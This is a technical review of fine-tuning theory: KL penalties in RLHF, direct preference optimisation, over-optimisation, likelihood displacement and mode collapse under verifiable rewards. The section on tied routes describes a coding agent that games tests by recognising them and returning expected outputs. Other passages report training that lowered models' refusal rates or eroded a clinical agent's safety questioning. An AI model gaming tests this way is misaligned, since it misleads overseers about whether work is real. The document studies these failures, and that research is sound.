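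The last row shows a serious bias. The forward KL goes to infinity as the probability of any response that the reference policy can give goes to zero, so a learner that gains from raising it can improve its score without limit by eliminating such responses. Its objective therefore has no optimum. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to high bias and variance in the gradient, which is consistent with this explanation.

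Shah and colleagues trained Qwen for 250 steps. At β = 0.05, adding the plain estimate to the reward produced better results than using the less noisy estimate in the loss, with average relative gains of 6.21 per cent on mathematics tests and 19.06 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.94 per cent) than on the sciences (3.65 per cent). The correct gradient therefore helped in every case, but these results don't show that it mainly protects abilities outside the training task. They also measured the models' forward KL and randomness, but neither explained the difference in performance.

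Tang and Munos saw less of a difference when they trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on the same kind of problems. At β = 0.001, the correct gradient and the less noisy estimate in the loss gave similar rewards for a given divergence. They suggest that the model stayed so close to the reference policy that the forward and reverse KL were nearly equal. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a much larger one that it initially differed from greatly, the correct gradient reduced the divergence, but the less noisy estimate barely reduced it.

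Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many programs apply a separate penalty to each token. Tang and Munos show that this leaves out how an early token affects the divergence of later tokens, so even a gradient that is correct for every token is only part of the gradient for the whole response. In the matching experiment, the full gradient reduced the divergence faster.

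Some developers also clip the log ratio so that a few extreme samples cannot destabilise training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that clipping creates a mismatch with J that more data doesn't remove. Clipping weakens the penalty where the policy has moved furthest from the reference. With β = 0.01 and a limit of 10 on the log ratio, the total penalty can never exceed 0.1, whereas the exact penalty would be 0.46 for a policy that always gave a response with reference probability 10⁻²⁰.

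### Long training runs

Developers use the penalty partly to prevent *over-optimisation*, in which the training reward keeps rising while performance on the real goal falls. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method without a KL penalty, rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems used for validation, peaked around step 140 and then fell while the training reward kept rising. They then made the best checkpoint the reference policy and continued training from it with different values of β.

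Without a penalty, accuracy fell immediately. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then collapsed. With β at 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. Huang and colleagues also tried penalising divergence from the original base model, and performance deteriorated quickly.

The reward checked the same thing in training and validation, so an inaccurate reward model does not explain this result. The gap identity covers only the training prompts, so a policy can get closer to the optimum on those prompts while getting worse at solving new problems.

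Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the form of the penalty. After 100 steps of further training, a stronger penalty had reduced the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much less. The model was still abandoning solutions that the reference policy could find, which the reverse KL penalizes only lightly. If a policy drops responses that make up half of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, its reverse KL is ln 2, so the penalty at β = 0.01 is only about 0.007.

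They repeated the runs with the squared estimate, got the same pattern, and concluded that the failure lies in the KL objective, not the estimator. This check is useful but doesn't fully settle the question. A penalty in the loss normally works token by token, which leaves out the effect on later tokens. Their software also made 16 updates for each batch of responses, and Shah and colleagues point out that all four versions in the table have biased gradients once the model has moved away from the policy that produced its samples.

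Accuracy did improve when Huang and colleagues added one correct answer from the reference policy to each group of 16 training responses and adjusted the updates to account for this mixture. Starting from the same peak, 200 more steps raised accuracy on AIME24 from 37.1 to 43.0 per cent. They chose the checkpoints by AIME24 score, which inflates that figure, but accuracy also rose from 15.2 to 18.1 per cent on the 2025 problems. The method has no guarantee comparable to the one for π*.

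Training without any KL penalty often works well for a while. In the runs by Shah and colleagues, smaller values of β gave better results on mathematics, and no penalty at all gave the best results when training a Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs. These runs all learned from fresh responses, but large training systems often save time by learning from responses from earlier versions of the model. In that setting, training without a penalty became unstable, while the two stable versions in the table remained stable. On this evidence, the penalty helps stabilise training on old data but doesn't reliably prevent over-optimisation.

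### When the optimum itself is bad

The optimal policy π* can itself be bad when the reward has extreme errors. A perfect implementation and unlimited training would not fix this, though they would solve the problems with estimators and small gaps. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards of the form U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the error. They focus on *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

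They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. These policies make extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose that the reference policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the average and produces a divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If V is not heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can have at most slightly better true quality, so nearly all of the extra reward is error.

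In this case Z is infinite, so the formula for π* does not apply and J has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that the policies in their proof are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on the learning dynamics. They think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, so real improvement remains possible.

A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so an optimum always exists, but it can be terrible. For example, if β = 0.01 and the reward model scores a useless response one point above everything else, the optimum gives that response almost every time, even if the reference policy gives it with probability 10⁻²⁰, because exp(1/0.01) is about 10⁴³. A learner that samples its own responses will practically never come across it, so the model stays useful only because training falls far short of the optimum, and more training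 or a better search would make it worse.

Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. If V and X are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimum grows without bound as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and they show that a natural weakening of it fails. In their example, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of quality. Very high rewards nevertheless come almost entirely from large errors on responses in that middle range. If one selects for ever higher rewards, the average true quality therefore levels off at 1, the top of the range, instead of growing without bound. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but within the range a better response needs a smaller error to reach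 a high reward, so selection favours the top.)

One study tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences from the chat model Llama 2 with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. In a separate search for unusually high scores, the best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out others that would raise the reward more for the same divergence.

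Earlier experiments found over-optimisation with small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is a more likely cause than heavy tails. Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the case of infinite reward, but it can introduce another error. For example, if a designer caps the profits and losses that a stock-trading agent learns from, the agent has no more reason to avoid a loss far beyond the cap than a loss at the cap.

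## Direct preference optimisation and its shared optimum with RLHF

Unlike fine-tuning with a KL penalty, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no reward model and no new responses from the model being trained. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They used the formula for the KL-regularised optimum to replace both stages of RLHF with a single loss on pairs of responses that people have already compared. Under ideal conditions, the policy that minimises this loss is the one RLHF aims for, but with real data and networks, minimising it can make the preferred responses less likely. In one experiment, using DPO to train two models to refuse harmful requests made them refuse less often.

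### From the optimum to the loss

RLHF usually fits its reward model with the *Bradley–Terry* model of preferences, which assumes that each response y has a reward r(y) and that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This probability is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal and 73 per cent when y₁'s reward is higher by 1.

For the optimal policy π*, the reward satisfies r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term β ln Z, which is infeasible to compute, cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives a predicted preference for any pair. The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the rater's actual choice:

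−ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]),

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The quantity β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the policy's *implicit reward*.

The equivalence with RLHF needs three assumptions: raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data contain unlimited comparisons that link all possible responses, and the network can represent π*. The average loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted preference matches the true one, which fixes the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Only one policy, π*, has all these ratios and probabilities that add up to 1. RLHF has the same optimum if its reward model is exact.

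### What the comparisons leave open

Nobody can compare every response a language model could write. In an example with one prompt and β = 0.1, the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 0.2 each, and all other responses share the remaining 0.6.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All others | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.693 |
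| trained, good outcome | 0.381 | 0.019 | 0.6 | 0.555 |
| trained, bad outcome | 0.027 | 0.00135 | 0.97 | 0.555 |

Both trained policies give the preferred response 20 times as often as the rejected one, and the loss depends only on that ratio. In the bad outcome, the preferred response is a seventh as likely as it was before training, and 97 per cent of the probability is on responses that nobody compared. More labels for this pair would not rule out that outcome. If raters choose the preferred response 57 per cent of the time, both policies minimise the expected loss, because 20 is the optimal ratio.

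Most pairs have only one label, so the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. It proves that a policy reaches the lowest possible loss by driving the probability of every rejected response to zero while keeping that of every preferred one above zero, however slightly. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses outside the data. A larger β slows this process but doesn't change its limit. At β = 0.1, bringing the loss on one pair down to 0.01 requires changing the ratio by a factor of about 10²⁰.

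A real network shares parameters between responses, so the proof does not apply to it directly. Fisch and colleagues argue that the case the proof covers is still fairly realistic, because models have billions of parameters and datasets often have one label per pair.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the response space the data must cover. Its *global coverage* condition requires that no possible policy gives any response more than C times as often as π_ref, which also generates the responses for comparison. If DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on those responses, the trained policy falls short of the optimum by at most order C√ε. Without global coverage there is no such bound. For example, if π_ref produces only two of three possible responses, the implicit reward can have a small error on those two while the trained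 policy still gives the third some probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

RLHF computes the KL penalty on fresh samples, so its optimal policy stays within a KL divergence of 2R/β from π_ref, where R is the largest absolute value of the learned reward. It therefore needs coverage only for policies within that distance.

For a language model, though, both bounds are too loose to use. The model gives nearly every string some probability, so global coverage holds, but a response with reference probability 10⁻²⁰ makes C at least 10²⁰, and ε would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁰ for the bound to be useful. The narrower condition barely helps. With β = 0.1 and R = 1, the permitted divergence is 20, and a policy within that limit can still give this response more than 40 per cent of the time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their constant for RLHF can be exponentially large and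 assume that it is reasonably small. Their result is better evidence of why online sampling helps than of how much it helps.

### Likelihood displacement

Several groups had already noticed that DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) investigated where the probability goes. They call the fall in the preferred responses' likelihood *likelihood displacement*, which is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

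Their simplest experiment uses single-token answers to one prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the lost probability moved to variants such as "yes".

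This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. It multiplies its internal state, a list of numbers, entry by entry with a similar list for each token, and adds up the products. A DPO update moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the lists have two entries, for negativity and brevity, with (1, 1) for "No", (2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". Adding the update direction, (−1, 1), to the state leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the three probabilities were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30. The ratio of "No" to "Never" rises from 8.5 to 63, but "Yes" becomes six times as likely.

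Displacement is therefore worst when the two responses are similar, because what they have in common cancels. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs, chosen at five levels of similarity from the public preference dataset UltraFeedback. The more similar the responses in each pair were, the more the likelihood of the preferred responses fell. It rose when the models were trained on the least similar pairs. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement.

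The safety experiment used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark. If only one response was a refusal, it was labelled as preferred. When both or neither refused, a separate reward model picked the preferred response. On the training prompts, DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

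For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Choosing between such responses at random gave similar results, which suggests that the reward model's preferences did not cause them. The training also had no competing goal of making the models more helpful. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless in that setting.

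In one experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred response slowly became more likely at first and then became less likely, while the rejected response became less likely throughout. Stopping early might therefore avoid some displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update also made reworded versions of the preferred response more likely. If updates spread to similar texts in this way, making a rejected response less likely could also make a similar preferred response less likely.

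DPO can also leave behaviour unchanged when the training figures look nearly perfect. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to teach a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one, the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 held-out requests when it wrote its own responses. The loss compares two given texts, so a refusal can become a thousand times more likely and still be too rare to appear.

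A drop in refusals after DPO can have causes other than displacement. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. DPO lowered the average refusal rate on unsafe prompts by 9.1 percentage points in one group of models and by 6.8 in another, which had seen different data at the end of pretraining. The voters may have preferred answers over refusals, in which case the models learned that preference from the data.

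### When the network cannot represent the optimum

A fall in the preferred response's probability can be desirable. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses on a line and a policy that can only shift probability towards one end or the other. Each response starts with a probability of one third. Suppose raters compare only the middle response and the worst one, which is at one end, and prefer the middle one. If DPO raises the middle response's score by 1 relative to the worst, the unseen response at the other end gains the same amount over the middle one. The probabilities become 0.67 for the unseen response, 0.24 for the middle one and 0.09 for the worst. If the unseen response is the best of the three, as in their example, the policy has generalised correctly.

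The same kind of generalisation can also lower the average reward. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) use a similar policy, but the middle response is the worst, with a reward of 1, and the ends have rewards of 2 and 3. They prove that DPO can fail here when β is large. The figures below use β = 1 for simplicity. If nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the one worth 2, DPO raises the probability of the latter to 0.67 and lowers that of the best response to 0.09, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.85. If nearly all the comparisons are between the two ends, the average reward rises to 2.20.

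These results assume unlimited data, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and exact minimisation of the loss. They arise because DPO is a *misspecified estimator*, meaning that the true reward is not among the implicit rewards the network can express. DPO instead finds the best fit among those rewards, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. RLHF with an exact reward cannot produce a policy with a lower average reward than the reference policy, because the reference policy is always available and incurs no penalty.

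The reference policy in this example gives each response a probability of one third, which meets the global coverage condition with C = 3. Global coverage alone therefore does not guarantee that DPO finds the best policy. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' bound, which is useful only if the error ε is small. A network that cannot represent the reward may never achieve a small error.

To correct the problem, Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the data. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the network cannot express, and the method discards them after training. With a large enough β, the minimum of the new loss comes arbitrarily close to the RLHF optimum. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on exam questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1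 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent with the correction. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1 to 32.6 per cent.

### Comparisons with online RLHF

RLHF can also do worse when the reward model's network is limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measures success by J under the true reward.

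| | Policy network can represent π* | Policy network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | equal | RLHF is at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO is at least as good | either can win |

They argue that the policy network has the harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas the optimal policy has to account for how good the likely continuations are at every token. A reward model may therefore be adequate at a size that is too small for the policy.

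They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), treating an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and an online version of DPO did better when only the reward model was weak.

Reward models can also learn from fewer comparisons than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. After n comparisons, DPO's error is of order d/n, while that of a suitable reward learner is of order k ln(d)/n. If 5 per cent of 4,096 features matter, DPO's error is about 2.4 times as large, ignoring constants. The version of the reward learner that is efficient to compute has a weaker guarantee. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, reward models did better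 than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

Earlier experiments seem to fit this account. According to Shi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found that RLHF outperformed DPO with a perfect reward, and Ivison and colleagues found that it could outperform DPO with a good reward model. Rafailov and colleagues originally found that DPO outperformed PPO, but with a reward model that Shi and colleagues consider weak. These studies used different models and data, and the explanation came after their results, so the small controlled tests are cleaner evidence for the theory, though not for how large models behave.

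### Online data, extra loss terms and filtering

Online DPO collects new comparisons of responses from the current policy. In the worked example, two responses from the bad trained policy would include at least one previously uncompared response 99.9 per cent of the time, so raters would soon see which responses had gained probability. Rare failures are harder to catch. If a harmful response has a probability of one in 10,000, a round of 1,000 pairs will not include it about 82 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues also prove that when the policy network is too limited, online DPO can remain worse than RLHF, even with a sampling method designed to imitate RLHF's objective.

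HyPO, proposed by Song and colleagues, needs fresh responses but no new labels. It adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates the penalty from the current policy's own responses, using a correct gradient. On a summarisation task with Pythia-2.8B, the penalty reduced the divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. PPO still had a higher win rate on this task.

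Many developers instead add a term to the loss that rewards a high likelihood for the preferred response. In the worked example, the bad outcome lowers the DPO loss by 0.139 but lowers the log-likelihood of the preferred response by 2.0, so any weight above 0.07 on the extra term gives that outcome a higher total loss than no training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that the likelihood of preferred responses fell little in training with such a term, but did not test the same training without it. The term also changes the optimum, so the equivalence with RLHF no longer holds. It would also hinder the useful generalisation in Song and colleagues' three-response example, because the preferred response there is not the best one.

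*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures, chosen to make the loss resist displacement. This also gives up the KL-regularised optimum. Changes to the loss do not reliably improve overall performance either. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple tests.

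Filtering removes the pairs that cause displacement and keeps the original loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rates. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Most of the high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5 per cent, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

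## Rewards that many different policies maximise

When developers train a language model on mathematics or code, they often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a problem has two correct answers, every mixture of them earns the maximum reward, so there are infinitely many optimal policies. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the reward does not single out any of them. Proving that a change preserves the set of optimal policies therefore does not establish which of them a model will learn.

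### Two correct answers and a wrong one

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1, and only A and B are correct. The average reward is 0.9, so under the same exact gradient flow as in the two-armed bandit, A's score rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B's at 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. A's score rises twice as fast because A is already twice as likely, so the ratio of A's probability to B's grows even though the two answers are equally good.

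| Time | A | B | C (wrong) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 58 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 560 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 5,300 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 30 |

This drift never stops. The two scores, θ_A and θ_B, change so that exp(−θ_A) and exp(−θ_B) fall at the same rate, which keeps their difference constant. B's score can therefore rise by at most ln 2 during training, while A's rises without limit. In the limit the policy always gives A, though the outcome would be B if their starting probabilities were swapped.

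Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version of the first step. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. For any two outcomes, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between the first outcome's probability times its advantage and the second's. They call the ratio's growth exponential, but it is slower than that because the advantages shrink as the wrong answer disappears. In the example, the ratio grows only with about the square root of time.

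GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, undoes part of this slowdown. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 with one wrong answer, the division makes the update toward each correct answer about four times as large.

Sampling can also determine which output a policy settles on when the starting point favours none. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs using GRPO and no KL penalty. Even when all outputs were equally likely at the start, the policy collapsed onto whichever one happened to be sampled more often. An output that has become rare seldom recovers. At a probability of one in 1,000, it appears in only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 samples,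 and each time it is missing, the outputs that do appear become more likely relative to it.

The layout of the task can also affect which optimal policy an agent learns. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two end points that earn the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with a bonus for randomness found both early in training but ended up at the 35-path end point almost every time. Reward shaping could presumably also influence which of two equally good routes an agent learns first, because by Wiewiora's equivalence a potential acts on a tabular learner as a set of starting values. Both routes would remain optimal.

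### What a KL penalty selects

With β = 0.1, the factor exp(r/β) in the KL-regularised optimum is about 22,000 for both A and B, so their probabilities stay at 2:1, and C's probability drops to about 5 in a million. Because the factor is the same for all correct answers, their ratios match the reference policy's at every β, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* notes. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the *filtered model*, the reference policy with all wrong answers removed. The filtered model is the closest always-correct policy to the reference policy.

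In theory a KL penalty breaks the tie, but only weakly. A policy that always gives A scores only 0.04 below the optimum at β = 0.1, and 0.0004 below it at β = 0.001. During training, when C has fallen to 1 per cent in the table, the reward raises the log ratio of A to B at a rate of 0.0059. A penalty with β = 0.1 would lower it at 0.023, about four times as fast, but one with β = 0.001 would lower it at only 0.00023, about a twenty-fifth as fast. With a weak penalty, the ratio therefore drifts first and would recover only if training continued long after accuracy had levelled off.

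The optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps both answers. Sinha and colleagues argue that KL penalties only oppose and soften the collapse, which fairly describes a short run with a small β but not the optimum.

An experiment in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* fits this account. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random whole number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The paper's main explanation is that the optimum itself is often concentrated. That could explain some of the runs that ended on 1, if the base model's preference was strong enough, but not the runs that ended on 2, because 1 would still be the more likely answer at the optimum.

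Dymetman notes that the penalty may also fail because the network may be unable to represent the filtered model. In his test, a small model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the base model produces one of them about 35 per cent of the time. The trained policy chooses the third token by looking only at the second, so it can't learn the rule directly. With exact gradients and β = 0.2, it put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on 000 alone.

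Limited representation explains why the policy dropped most of the correct sequences, but probably not why it then collapsed to nearly a single one. Such a restricted policy can pick any first token and copy it twice, which is always correct. If it keeps 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions, it stays closer to the base model than a policy that always writes 000, so it scores higher on the penalised objective at every β. Gradient ascent nevertheless ended up near the single-sequence policy, and smaller values of β only brought it closer. Imperfect optimisation, which Dymetman mentions as a separate problem, seems to have caused a good part of the collapse.

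### Lost solutions in larger models

Researchers usually measure this kind of collapse by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is its average accuracy on a single attempt, and Pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *The Choice of Divergence* that training with verifiable rewards frequently raises Pass@1 while lowering Pass@k.

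In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then collected 16 responses from both the base model and the trained model to each of 240 questions from six benchmarks, and used a language model to sort the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the drop. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while all 16 responses from the trained model used the same one.

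Training removed some strategies, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This doesn't show that those strategies were new, since a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time will be missing from 16 responses 44 per cent of the time. Training can also make rare successes more common. On BoxNet, a task that the base model seldom solved, Pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and Pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On the AIME 2024 problems, Pass@1 rose but Pass@1024 fell.

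Cheng and colleagues also analyse a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then writes an answer. They remark in passing that without a KL penalty, training collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. The three-answer calculation confirms this for a softmax policy on one prompt with exact gradients. With sampled answers it is only a tendency, as the collapse from equal probabilities shows. Their theorems cover a tiny but positive penalty, where the strategies that remain keep the same proportions as in the base model. Which strategies remain on a new problem depends on which ones earned reward on similar training problems. If none of them works on the new problem, the model loses an ability it had before training.

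### When a safe and an unsafe route tie

These results suggest a safety problem, though this is an inference from the theory and the studies did not measure it. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded when a set of tests passes. It can fix the bug, or it can write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. If both routes earn the same reward, both are optimal, and the starting policy, the optimiser and chance determine which one the agent learns. If A is the test-recognising route and B is the genuine fix, plain gradient flow leads to an agent that always cheats.

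The drift can also make the agent safer. If the agent starts with 89 per cent genuine fixes, 1 per cent cheating and 10 per cent failures, plain gradient flow cuts cheating to about 0.1 per cent by the time failures fall to 0.1 per cent. The optimum under a KL penalty would leave cheating at about 1.1 per cent, because the penalty preserves the reference policy's ratio of genuine fixes to cheating, whichever of the two it favours.

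Exact ties are also easily broken. When the KL penalty is weak, a tiny extra reward for one route, perhaps because its answers are shorter, is enough to make the optimal policy strongly favour that route, even though nobody chose this. Routes that tie in training may also have different consequences later, since a strategy that was harmless on the training problems can carry over to problems where it does harm.

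A direct test would vary the starting policy of a model that can choose between two equally rewarded routes, one safer than the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports a related result, but the routes in its experiment were not equally rewarded. The agents handled requests for medication refills and could question the patient first. Supervised training had taught them a careful procedure, in which they asked an average of 2.8 questions per case. GRPO then raised their overall score from 0.318 to 0.431, largely by cutting the number of questions to 1.3. On high-risk cases, their score fell from 0.195 to 0.032, below the untrained model's 0.151. A separate measure of high-risk support did not reflect this drop, staying at its maximum of 1.00 throughout. Asking fewer questions was the easiest way to raise the reward, and this was enough to erode a safety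 procedure the model had already learned.

### Changing the target

Most proposed remedies replace the tie with a specific target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* introduces a remedy called MARA, which raises the reward of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, MARA would raise B's reward to 1 + 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 1.07. This exactly offsets B's lower starting probability, so the optimal policy gives A and B equally often. On the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with MARA learned to produce both in nearly equal shares.

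MARA's effects on more realistic tasks were smaller. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer creative questions, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 with GRPO and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, and only the larger gain exceeded that. A measure based on the answers' meaning showed no improvement over GRPO.

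Lochab and colleagues instead add a penalty for uneven probabilities among the correct answers. Their method, UCPO, gives rarer correct answers a larger share of each update. They tested it without a KL penalty on three models and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Average Pass@1, GRPO | Average Pass@1, UCPO | Average Pass@64, GRPO | Average Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
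| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

Pass@64 improved for all three models, though the smallest lost about two points of Pass@1. Gains on single benchmarks are less certain. For example, the larger DeepSeek model's ten-point rise on AIME 2024 is a difference of three problems out of 30.

As written, the MARA and UCPO objectives are maximised by giving equal probability to every correct text, rather than to every method of solution. There are vastly more long texts than short ones, so a model that reached this optimum would presumably write extremely long answers. The benefits come from moving the model a little way towards the optimum, and reaching it would be undesirable.

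Sinha and colleagues avoid this by counting outcomes instead of texts. Their *inverse probability scaling* divides an outcome's reward by how often it appears in the sampled group, so outcomes no longer benefit from being common at the start. In the three-answer example, the scores of A and C now each fall at a rate of 0.2, and B's rises at 0.4. The scores stop changing when A and B each have probability one half and C has probability zero.

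They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has many valid solutions, and measured what share of them the trained model could produce. Compared with GRPO, the method raised this share from 16 to 44 per cent on causal graphs, from 32 to 90 per cent on three-dimensional structures and from 10 to 61 per cent on Boolean programs. However, the method requires a way to identify when two answers are the same outcome, and its estimates of how common each outcome is can be noisy. On the causal task, the result ranged from 18 to 44 per cent depending on the group size and on how the researchers limited extreme weights.

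Their results on molecule design are harder to interpret. On one task, their method found 1,478 good molecules in 5,000 evaluations, while the standard method, REINVENT, found about one. In the MARA experiments, which used a reward with the same name and the same threshold, REINVENT found its first 100 good molecules in about 1,430 evaluations. The baseline may therefore have been unusually weak in the newer comparison.

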